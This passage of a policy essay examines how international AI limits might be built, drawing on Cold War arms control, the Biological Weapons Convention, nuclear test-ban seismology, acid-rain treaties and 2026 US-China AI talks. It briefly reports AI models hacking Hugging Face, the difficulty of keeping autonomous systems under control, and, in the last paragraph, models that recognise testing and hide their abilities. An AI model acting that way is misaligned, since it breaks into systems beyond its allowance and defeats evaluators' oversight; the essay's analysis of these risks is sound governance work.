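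Customers also have power but weak motives to use it. Most will buy the best model at a given price unless a regulator or a scandal gives them a reason not to. Governments could provide that reason through their own purchasing or by closing their markets. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that do not meet basic safety requirements. A country with a large market could then influence foreign developers without a treaty.

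How far that influence would reach depends on whether a developer can satisfy one market without changing its conduct in others. Schwab and colleagues review two opposing views. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers fuller documents. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and maintaining a different model for each market would cost too much, so companies that sign the code would follow it worldwide. The second view is more plausible for safeguards built into a model during training than for reports about it. But customers have leverage only over a company that wants to sell to them, and a developer can use a dangerous model internally before it has anything to sell.

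Chip suppliers are therefore the closest equivalent to the banks, provided that governments penalise them for supplying a developer that breaks the limit. An orchestrator could provide the standard, the evaluations and the list, but states would have to impose the penalties. They would also have to accept the list when it named their own companies or their own secret projects, which need no outside investors, insurers or customers.

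## How confidence-building can lead to inspection

Neither the United States nor China is likely to admit inspectors while it suspects the other of using inspections to get ahead. Defenders of soft governance want to reduce that suspicion first, through confidence-building measures such as warning each other of incidents, exchanging data or inviting visitors. The rivals would move on to inspections and limits as each came to trust the other to keep its word. Arms control in Europe followed roughly this path between 1975 and 1990. The states that banned biological weapons in 1972 also began with a promise, but they have never set up inspections.

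### What a costly signal reveals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out the logic in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, a trustworthy state prefers shared restraint to getting ahead, as in the assurance game, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit a rival that holds back. No government can tell which kind it is facing. Promises don't help, because both kinds would make them. An action is more informative if a trustworthy state would risk it but an untrustworthy one would find it too risky to take just for show. Kydd calls such an action a costly signal.

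Suppose a government thinks there is a chance t that its rival is trustworthy. The rival then takes some step that every trustworthy state would take, but that an untrustworthy state would take only with probability x. By Bayes' rule, the government's trust should rise to:

t / (t + (1 − t)·x)

In the earlier example where falling behind would be a disaster, a state had to be 90 percent sure of its rival before it would hold back. If it starts at 60 percent, the effect of one step depends on how many untrustworthy states would imitate it:

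| Chance that an untrustworthy state takes the step (x) | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 (the step costs nothing) | 60% |
| 0.9 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 79% |
| 1 in 6 | 90% |

Two smaller steps can replace one large one. If an untrustworthy state would take the first step with probability 0.4 and, having taken it, would take the second with probability 0.4, trust rises to 79 percent after the first step and 90 percent after the second. Repeating the first step would not have the same effect, because a state that could fake it once can probably do so again. Governments therefore learn little from repeated friendly meetings, so the steps have to become more demanding.

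An untrustworthy state will take a confidence-building step just to look sincere if the trust it gains is worth more than what it gives up. In the earlier model, undetected cheating could bring an extra 17 a year, so a state hoping for that much would give up 2 to gain trust. Raising the stakes too early creates this incentive. If two rivals go straight from exchanging visits to capping their best models, the visits don't show that either is sincere, since a state planning to break the cap would have made them too.

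Smaller stages make deception less attractive, but a patient cheater might complete them all for what it could gain by cheating at the end. The stages deter such a cheater only if it gives up more by completing them than it would gain, or if they reduce that gain. Inspections can reduce it, because inspectors who gain access at an early stage make later cheating harder to hide. Steps that let others see something are therefore more valuable than equally large sacrifices that don't.

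The model is less tidy in practice. A trustworthy state may refuse a step because it fears spies, so refusal is weak evidence of bad faith. The gain from cheating can also grow between steps, which is a particular problem with AI. A state that plans to cheat may accept a concession it would have found too damaging last year, because it now hopes to win a larger lead next year.

### From notices to inspections in Europe

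During the Cold War, each alliance in Europe worried that the other's military exercises might be cover for an attack. The fear was reasonable, since the Soviet Union had used exercises to prepare for its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. In August 1975, 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act. They agreed, among other things, to notify one another at least 21 days before holding an exercise with more than 25,000 troops.

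This undertaking was modest. Under the text, it was voluntary, hosts could decide whether to invite observers, and the Soviet Union had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders. Both alliances gave notice of most large manoeuvres, but the Warsaw Pact seldom invited Western observers. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced an exercise called Zapad-81 without giving the number of troops, which was about 100,000. The American government called this a violation but had no right to send inspectors.

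Negotiators began meeting in Stockholm in January 1984 to agree on stricter measures. The Soviet Union had long treated on-site inspection as legalized spying. In August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of its general staff, came to the conference and accepted inspection on Soviet soil. The states adopted the Stockholm Document the following month.

Under the new rules, a state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers from all the other states if it involved 17,000 troops or more. It could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it had listed it in a calendar sent out the previous November. Any state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The host had to agree within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours. The inspectors could then spend 48 hours examining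 the area from the ground and the air. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Hosts could keep inspectors out of military installations and other sensitive places.

American officers made the first such inspection in August 1987, near Minsk. In addition to watching each other's forces, the two alliances agreed to limit them in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

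| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Conventional forces treaty, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Voluntary political commitment | Mandatory political commitment | Binding treaty |
| Main duty | 21 days' notice above 25,000 troops | 42 days' notice from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Limits for each alliance: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters |
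| Soviet territory covered | A 250 km border strip | Up to the Urals | Up to the Urals |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | Annual quotas at declared sites, with no right of refusal |

The treaty's inspectors named the declared site they wanted to visit only after arriving in the country. Once the cuts were complete, the number of inspections each state had to accept per year was 15 percent of the number of its declared units and facilities. Inspectors could also ask to visit undeclared places, but the host could refuse. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

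The Stockholm Document is the most useful precedent for soft governance. It was not legally binding, so no parliament had to ratify it, but it gave states a right of inspection that their rivals could not refuse. A political agreement between the United States and China could in principle do the same for data centres without Senate approval. But the Stockholm inspectors watched soldiers in open country. Inspectors at data centres would have to enter buildings that hold a company's most valuable secrets, the kind of place that the Stockholm Document let host states keep closed.

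Neutral countries made the process easier. Finland hosted the signing in 1975, and Sweden hosted the conference that began in 1984. They also worked with Austria, Switzerland and others to draft compromises that neither alliance could easily have proposed. They acted much as an orchestrator might between rival AI powers, though the superpowers still decided what to accept.

### Was it the process or Gorbachev?

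The obvious rival explanation is that Soviet policy changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. The timing supports this explanation. Ten years of notices had not led to inspections, and the Stockholm talks had made little progress in their first year. Eighteen months after Gorbachev took office, the Soviet Union accepted inspections it had resisted for decades.

From 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact also held talks in Vienna on reducing their troops in central Europe. They could not agree even on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had there, and the talks ended in 1989 without a treaty. If the Helsinki notices had been building trust on their own, they should have made some difference in Vienna, since the talks involved many of the same governments and a closely related subject.

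Kydd's theory fits this history better than a simple account of growing familiarity. He treats several of Gorbachev's later decisions as costly signals, including the treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the promise in December 1988 to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for a deal. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have been very unlikely to give up thousands of tanks there just to appear peaceful. On this reading, Soviet aims changed first, and the signals made the change believable to others.

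Confidence-building probably still helped. Gorbachev inherited a forum, a membership and agreed terms for describing exercises, so he could prove his intentions by tightening existing rules instead of inventing a new system. His generals may also have found it easier to accept inspectors in the field first and at missile factories later. But the process gave a quick way to cooperate to a government that already wanted to, and there is little evidence that it can persuade a reluctant one.

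Even the successful part of the process gave cause for suspicion. Before the Soviet Union signed the conventional forces treaty, its military moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It also reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence and argued that their equipment did not count towards the limits. The other parties held up ratification until Moscow backed down on the divisions in 1991. The parties could identify the problem and bargain over it because they had already agreed on definitions and exchanged figures.

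The treaty broke down as rivalry between Russia and NATO returned. NATO members refused to ratify a 1999 update until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally left in 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty. The measures descended from Stockholm also failed in February 2022, when Ukraine used them to ask Russia to explain the forces massing on the Ukrainian border and Russia did not answer.

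A costly signal is evidence of a government's intentions at the time it sends the signal. Gorbachev's concessions were weak evidence of what a Russian president would want twenty years later. An AI limit would have the same problem after a change of leadership in either country, and a new leader could exploit a lead in AI much faster than anyone could rebuild a tank army. Trust might persuade governments to admit inspectors, but the inspectors would need to keep their access after the trust had gone.

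### Biological weapons and the cost of promising first

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The United States had announced in 1969 that it was giving up its biological weapons. In Kydd's terms, this should have been a costly signal. But even a real sacrifice reveals nothing if the other side cannot see it, and the Soviet Union could not tell whether the Americans had really stopped. Ken Alibek, who later became deputy head of the main Soviet programme, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the announcement.

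Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme and hid much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation, Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to investigate on site. The outside world learned the scale of the programme largely from a scientist who defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had existed in 1992.

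To build confidence, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Until the 2020s, fewer than half of the members submitted a declaration in a typical year. The Soviet Union filed declarations from 1987 while continuing its secret weapons programme.

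This is the case where x is close to 1 in the formula. A country with a hidden weapons programme can fill in the form as easily as an honest one, and perhaps more willingly. Higher participation would have made the declarations more useful for public health but not much better as evidence of compliance. The Helsinki notices were also simple declarations, but a false notice carried some risk because satellites could detect whether a tank division had moved, though not what was growing in a fermenter.

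From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspicious sites. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies without catching determined cheats. American AI developers could make almost the same argument about inspections today.

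In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on compliance, verification and other subjects, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. As of 2026 the convention still has no inspectorate, and creating one would take a further agreement. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

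These two histories differ partly because tanks are easier to count than microbes. AI has features of both, since a large data centre is conspicuous but the work inside it is easy to hide. Confidence-building is therefore more likely to lead to limits on computing sites than on research.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue of the year in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Days later, Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington.

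Both governments then published what they had agreed. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version, which is nearly identical but uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House said the two sides had agreed on this term. The Chinese text doesn't use it.

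Berkowitz also noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Little had changed by 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Helsinki notices, though weak, had a troop threshold and a notice period from the start.

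According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said a week earlier that the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

Three days before that meeting, the United States tightened its chip restrictions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new measures also cover advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The United States had also combined friendly talks with hostile measures around the leaders' meeting in May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes American sanctions on Chinese companies and a White House accusation of "industrial-scale" AI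 theft.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but the account mentions no specific measure on AI safety.

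Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also used the visit to oppose global rules, warning that regulation could hamper innovation. He was somewhat more open to limits in an NBC interview the same day. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports him saying that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what these would be.

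Bessent reported the most specific result. He told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in major military actions that use AI. Xiong's account of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement. It would extend a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks doesn't mention a further session of the AI dialogue, which both governments had scheduled for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

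### Which of these steps are costly signals

Most of the steps agreed so far would cost an untrustworthy government almost nothing.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 | Cost to a government that plans to race |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on risks and benefits | Held in September; a further session was due in November | Almost none |
| Incident channel | Agreed, but with no public rules for using it | Almost none to set up; potentially high to use honestly |
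| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | Low, unless it covers unreleased models |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Announced by Bessent | Almost none while nobody can check |
| Advance notice of large data centres | Not among the agreed measures | Moderate, because satellites could expose a false notice |
| Visits to sites chosen by the other side | Not among the agreed measures | High |

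Modest measures can still be worth having. An incident channel, like a hotline, could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, even if neither trusted the other any more than before. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for getting into the habit of talking before an emergency. The habit matters because a hotline works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

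A government could send costly signals through the channel by reporting its own failures. Roytburg mentions that OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's network, a prompt warning from Washington would help the victim but also embarrass the developer and reveal what its model could do. A government intent on hiding its most capable systems would be reluctant to send such a warning. One warning sent before the other side had found the intrusion would be better evidence of good faith than several rounds of talks.

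The chip restrictions cost American companies potential sales, but they signal determination to stay ahead. They don't prove that Washington would cheat on a limit, since a government that sincerely wanted mutual restraint but distrusted China would probably impose them too. But Beijing has little reason to interpret them so generously. Bessent himself said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

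Xi's appeals for cooperation are no more revealing. China wants the chip controls loosened, and Roytburg observes that Xi's language lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party. A country that is behind can also gain from slowing the front-runner, whether or not it would keep to a limit itself. China could send a more convincing signal by offering foreign experts access to one of its unreleased models.

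The two countries may prefer to start with whatever is easiest. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says that early results in an area such as farm trade could build mutual trust. Farm deals may improve relations, but they reveal very little about whether a government would secretly train a forbidden model. A quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks, even if neither side had done anything wrong on AI. The talks began within the trade consultations, and Ng reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

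Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a different sequence to the Security Council in September. As Roytburg describes it, countries would begin with small agreements acceptable to all, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that the first stage may not lead to the second. Nearly every country could accept the ban in 1972 partly because none had to prove compliance, and more than fifty years later they still don't have to.

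It may therefore be better to start with a less important commitment that outsiders can check than with an important one that they can't. The nearest equivalent to the Helsinki notices would be for each government to announce every new data centre above a certain power capacity some months before it opens. Each side could check the announcements against its own satellite pictures. The next step would be a small annual quota of visits, at first only to confirm a building's power supply and count its chips. Because a secret project could be elsewhere, early visits would be only modest evidence of a government's intentions. But they would give both countries practice in receiving inspectors, and if one country refused a visit, the other could see that it had broken the agreement.

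## How shared science can prepare binding rules

If the United States and China agreed to announce every large data centre, they would still have to decide how to measure a data centre's size and how to check the figure. Scientists from rival countries can work on these questions long before their governments agree on a limit. An orchestrator can give them money, a meeting place and a mandate, and governments can send experts without giving up any power.

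Joint research can prepare a binding rule in three ways:

- It can establish that a danger is real, which may change what governments want.
- It can produce an agreed way to measure whatever the rule would limit, so that governments can define the rule.
- It can design and test instruments, so that governments can check whether others are keeping the rule.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Governments might agree that AI is dangerous without knowing how to count what they want to restrict. They might also be able to monitor something very well but be unwilling to give it up.

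Measurement can look like a detail, but a mistake in it can make an honest state look like a cheat. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Foreign seismologists estimated the yield Y from the magnitude m of the seismic waves, using a formula of this form:

m = a + b·log₁₀(Y)

American scientists had worked out a and b mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, transmits them better, so a is larger there. Seismologists found that b is roughly 0.75 and that a is roughly 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan. With those values, the Nevada formula would give about 440 kilotons for a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the American government said the Soviet Union had probably broken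 the limit, while many American seismologists thought it had not. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. Both ratified the treaty two years later, after adding stricter verification.

### The seismologists who started before the treaty

Underground nuclear tests are the hardest to verify, because their seismic waves can resemble those of an earthquake. Governments also had reasons to exaggerate the difficulty or play it down. In 1957 the United States carried out the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the American Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it only up to 400 kilometres away, then raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres after seismologists protested.

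The following year, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and discussed a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts. It would have identified 90 percent of earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to examine the rest, which the Soviet Union estimated at 20 a year and the United States at 100. Nobody built the network. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because scientists could not yet verify a ban on them well enough.

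Experts continued to meet occasionally until 1973. Two researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, then concluded that such meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, although there was no treaty for it to support. Scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies, and other countries such as Sweden and India took part. Chinese scientists had joined by 1986.

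The group had to specify a network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse their data. It did not have to decide whether governments should ban tests or whether anyone had cheated. Members agreed on two levels of data. Each station would routinely send a few figures for every tremor, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only on request, when an event looked suspicious.

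The group then tested its design in three large trials. In 1984 stations exchanged the routine figures, mostly over the weather services' telex network. In 1991 they added full recordings, sent over faster links. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. The last trial ran from January 1995 to 2000. More than 50 countries took part, and a single prototype centre in Arlington collected data in real time. Its reviewed bulletins covered 99,212 events.

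Most of these events were natural earthquakes, so the scientists could practise monitoring a test ban without anyone having to set off a bomb or admit to one. Politics still affected how much data they could exchange. The Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings in August 1986, the same month it accepted military inspections at the Stockholm conference.

Negotiations on a complete test ban began in 1994. The experts had planned their third test around 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, and the 1996 treaty specified 50 and 120. Ringdal and his co-authors write that the negotiators relied heavily on the expert group's work. Two of them are former members of the group and might exaggerate its influence, but the two designs are similar, which supports their account. The treaty also provided for three other networks modelled on the seismic one.

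| Network | Facilities | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations | Waves in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low sounds in the atmosphere |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

The Arlington centre later transferred its software to the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna, where many of the group's members continued their work.

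### A working monitor for a treaty not in force

By November 2021 the treaty organisation had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities. The system detected nuclear explosions by India and Pakistan in 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, the first of which probably had a yield below one kiloton. The stations also recorded the earthquake that caused the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and radiation from the 2011 Fukushima accident, so governments have reasons beyond arms control to pay for them.

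The organisation distributes data, but as Ringdal and colleagues explain, the treaty leaves member states to judge possible violations, so each needs its own experts or access to someone else's. Norway's parliament told the country's monitoring agency to act as if the treaty were already in force.

The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999, when the experts' third test had been running for four years.

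The delay matters most for very small explosions. President Clinton conceded, in a passage quoted by the National Academies, that existing systems would not detect these "with high confidence". The United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. On-site inspections might be able to settle such accusations, but members can't request one until the treaty is in force.

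Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and very few since. The monitoring system may have helped, because a state can no longer expect to hide a large explosion. But it cannot explain most of the decline, because the Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the experts' final trial had begun. Both already had large arsenals and decades of test data, so they had less to gain from further explosions than a new nuclear power would.

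### From acid rain to sulphur limits

European governments had more success turning shared science into binding limits on air pollution. In the late 1960s, the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from other countries was making Scandinavian lakes acidic. The countries blamed for the sulphur had little reason to accept this. In the 1970s, eleven countries, including some of those blamed, measured the pollution together through the OECD and confirmed that large amounts crossed borders.

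More than 30 states from both sides of the Cold War signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979. It set no specific emission cuts but supported a joint monitoring programme, EMEP, which had begun two years earlier and had modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow. Governments could report either their emissions from each square of a map or only the sulphur that crossed their borders. The second option suited the Soviet Union, which did not want to reveal where its industry was.

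EMEP combined emissions figures with weather records to calculate where the sulphur went, and compared the results with measurements on the ground. In simplified form, the calculation was:

Dᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·Eⱼ

Here Eⱼ is the amount of sulphur that country j emits, Aᵢⱼ is the share that falls on country i, and Dᵢ is the total that country i receives from all countries. The tables showed how much each country's pollution contributed to the damage in every other. Governments could also use them to roughly check one another's figures, since a large false report would not match the measurements.

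Evidence of damage at home led some governments to support emissions cuts. West Germany had resisted them but changed its position in 1982, after reports that its forests were dying. Some of those reports later proved exaggerated. In a 1985 protocol, states promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the flow across their borders, by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. All 21 parties met the target, and together they cut emissions by more than half.

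This record is less impressive than it looks. Politicians chose the 30 percent figure because it was simple, not because scientists had calculated it. Many of the parties were already reducing emissions for other reasons, and large polluters such as Britain and Poland stayed out. Downs and colleagues raised the same problem of depth about other treaties.

The next sulphur protocol, signed in 1994, used the science more directly. Ecologists had mapped critical loads, the amounts of pollution that different ecosystems can absorb without significant harm. A computer model from an international research institute in Austria then calculated the cheapest set of national cuts that would bring sulphur closer to those levels. Equal percentage cuts would waste money because a ton cut does more good in some countries than in others. If 30 percent of one country's sulphur falls on sensitive lakes and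 only 5 percent of another's does, each ton cut in the first country does six times as much good.

Meeting every critical load would have cost too much, so negotiators aimed to close 60 percent of the gap between 1990 pollution levels and the critical loads. Each country received its own target, although some agreed to smaller cuts than the model suggested. Britain joined this time and promised to cut its emissions by 80 percent from 1980 levels by 2010.

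Cutting sulphur emissions was an easier problem than restraining a race for AI. A country that broke its promise to cut emissions saved money on filters and cleaner fuel, but it gained no military lead and continued to damage its own lakes and forests. EMEP's success therefore suggests that joint science can define and check a limit, but it is weaker evidence that joint science can persuade rivals to accept one.

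### What the AI bodies are doing

The most established effort to assess the dangers of AI began at the Bletchley summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) brings together evidence from more than 100 experts on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it creates and ways to manage them. Its advisory panel included nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union, but the experts controlled the text.

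The UN's scientific panel has 40 members from around the world, including two from the United States and two from China. They serve in a personal capacity. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks could lead to catastrophe. It found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It was less sure about the risk of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and wrote that the extent of this risk remains poorly understood.

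At the launch, Secretary-General Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). However, agreement between the UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report is less independent confirmation than it might seem, because the panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio leads that report and co-chairs the panel.

The General Assembly restricted the UN panel to non-military matters, so it can study the danger of losing control of AI but not the military advantage a country might gain by racing. Governments will weigh both when they decide whether to accept a limit. A comprehensive report is due in 2027. Mila (2026), Bengio's research institute, says the panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May of that year.

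Government AI institutes do more of the work on measurement. They formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a change of mandate as well as name. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

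The network has held three joint testing exercises. One examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Another, completed in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

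In 2026 the network also finished its first guide to good practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide's advice on how to choose tests, make scores comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. These details would matter a great deal to a limit on capability, because the same model could pass in one country and fail in another if one country's laboratory gave it more time or better tools.

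| Body | Establishing the danger | Agreeing on measurement | Building instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts | Not its task | Yes | Yes |
| EMEP and related research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Reviews existing methods | No |
| UN scientific panel | Yes, outside military uses | Reviews existing methods | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Partly, through joint tests | Yes, for model testing | Tests for models, but none for tracking chips or training runs |

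None of the three AI bodies is building the instruments that a compute limit would need. Other researchers are designing some of them, such as network taps and chip meters, but no intergovernmental group is testing a complete system. China is not a member of the network, so even the network's agreed methods lack the support of one of the two main rivals. The American member is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which wrote that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" there (NIST, 2026). That is normal for a government body. The seismologists also represented governments, but their group included both superpowers.

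An orchestrator could help fill this gap by sponsoring a similar group for AI, with American and Chinese experts and no authority over the limit. Ordinary training runs could serve as test cases, as earthquakes did for the seismologists. A volunteer might train a weather model in a data centre while foreign experts estimated the computing power it used from electricity and network readings. The volunteer would then open its records so that everyone could check the estimates. Repeated trials would supply the false-alarm rates that Ansari could not find. They would reveal less about deliberate evasion, because testing for that would require a second team that tried to disguise its work.

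### When governments already know enough

Better evidence does not remove a conflict of interest, because a state may understand a danger and still expect to gain more from taking the risk. The history of the nuclear test ban supports this objection. By the late 1960s, seismic monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. In 1969, seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, concluded that instruments could detect explosions of ten kilotons or more anywhere in the world. Yet the nuclear powers continued testing for decades, mainly because they wanted new weapons.

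The seismologists' work therefore does not explain why governments decided to stop nuclear testing. It mattered after political conditions had changed, when negotiators could adopt a network that rival states had already tried out together. The talks lasted just over two and a half years and ended without the unanimity the disarmament conference required. As IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts, the UN General Assembly then adopted the treaty by a vote. Without the seismologists' preparation, governments that opposed the ban would have had a better excuse for delay.

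Britain's change of position on sulphur also had more than one cause. EMEP's calculations had shown for years how much British pollution reached Scandinavia. By 1994, British power companies were replacing coal with gas, which made cuts much cheaper. The government knew from the science which cuts would help most, but the lower cost made it more willing to promise them.

Kalfagianni and Young find that information helped move powerful states toward a binding treaty on mercury pollution. The United States, China and India had all preferred a voluntary approach, but governments began negotiating a binding treaty after the UN Environment Programme supplied new information. This information was less about how serious the problem was than about other factors that led states to rethink their interests in trade. Kalfagianni and Young conclude that such knowledge works only in combination with power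 and interests. Here, domestic politics changed in the United States, and the European Union had pushed for a treaty from the start.

For AI, the most useful finding for preparing binding rules would be evidence that a model could escape its developer's control, since that would change what a government expects to gain by racing. The evidence would be more persuasive if American and Chinese scientists had tested it together, because each government might otherwise suspect the other of inventing a danger to slow it down.

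### Evidence that companies hold

Seismologists could study Soviet explosions without Soviet permission. The United States paid for a large group of seismometers in Norway partly because the rock there carried signals from Soviet tests well. Instruments in another country can detect much less about a data centre, and the company that built a new model usually holds the best evidence about it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that AI companies design most of the methods for testing their own models' safety. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Without independent testing, the public must largely rely on developers' goodwill. Tony Oweke told Stokel-Walker that companies know far more about the technology than the governments and international bodies meant to oversee them.

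Even with access to a model, evaluators might miss a dangerous ability, because the panel reports that some models can recognise when they are being tested and might then hide what they can do. The seismologists never faced this problem, since earthquakes don't change when they are measured. AI evaluators may need to examine a model's internal workings, which requires closer access than most companies give outsiders.

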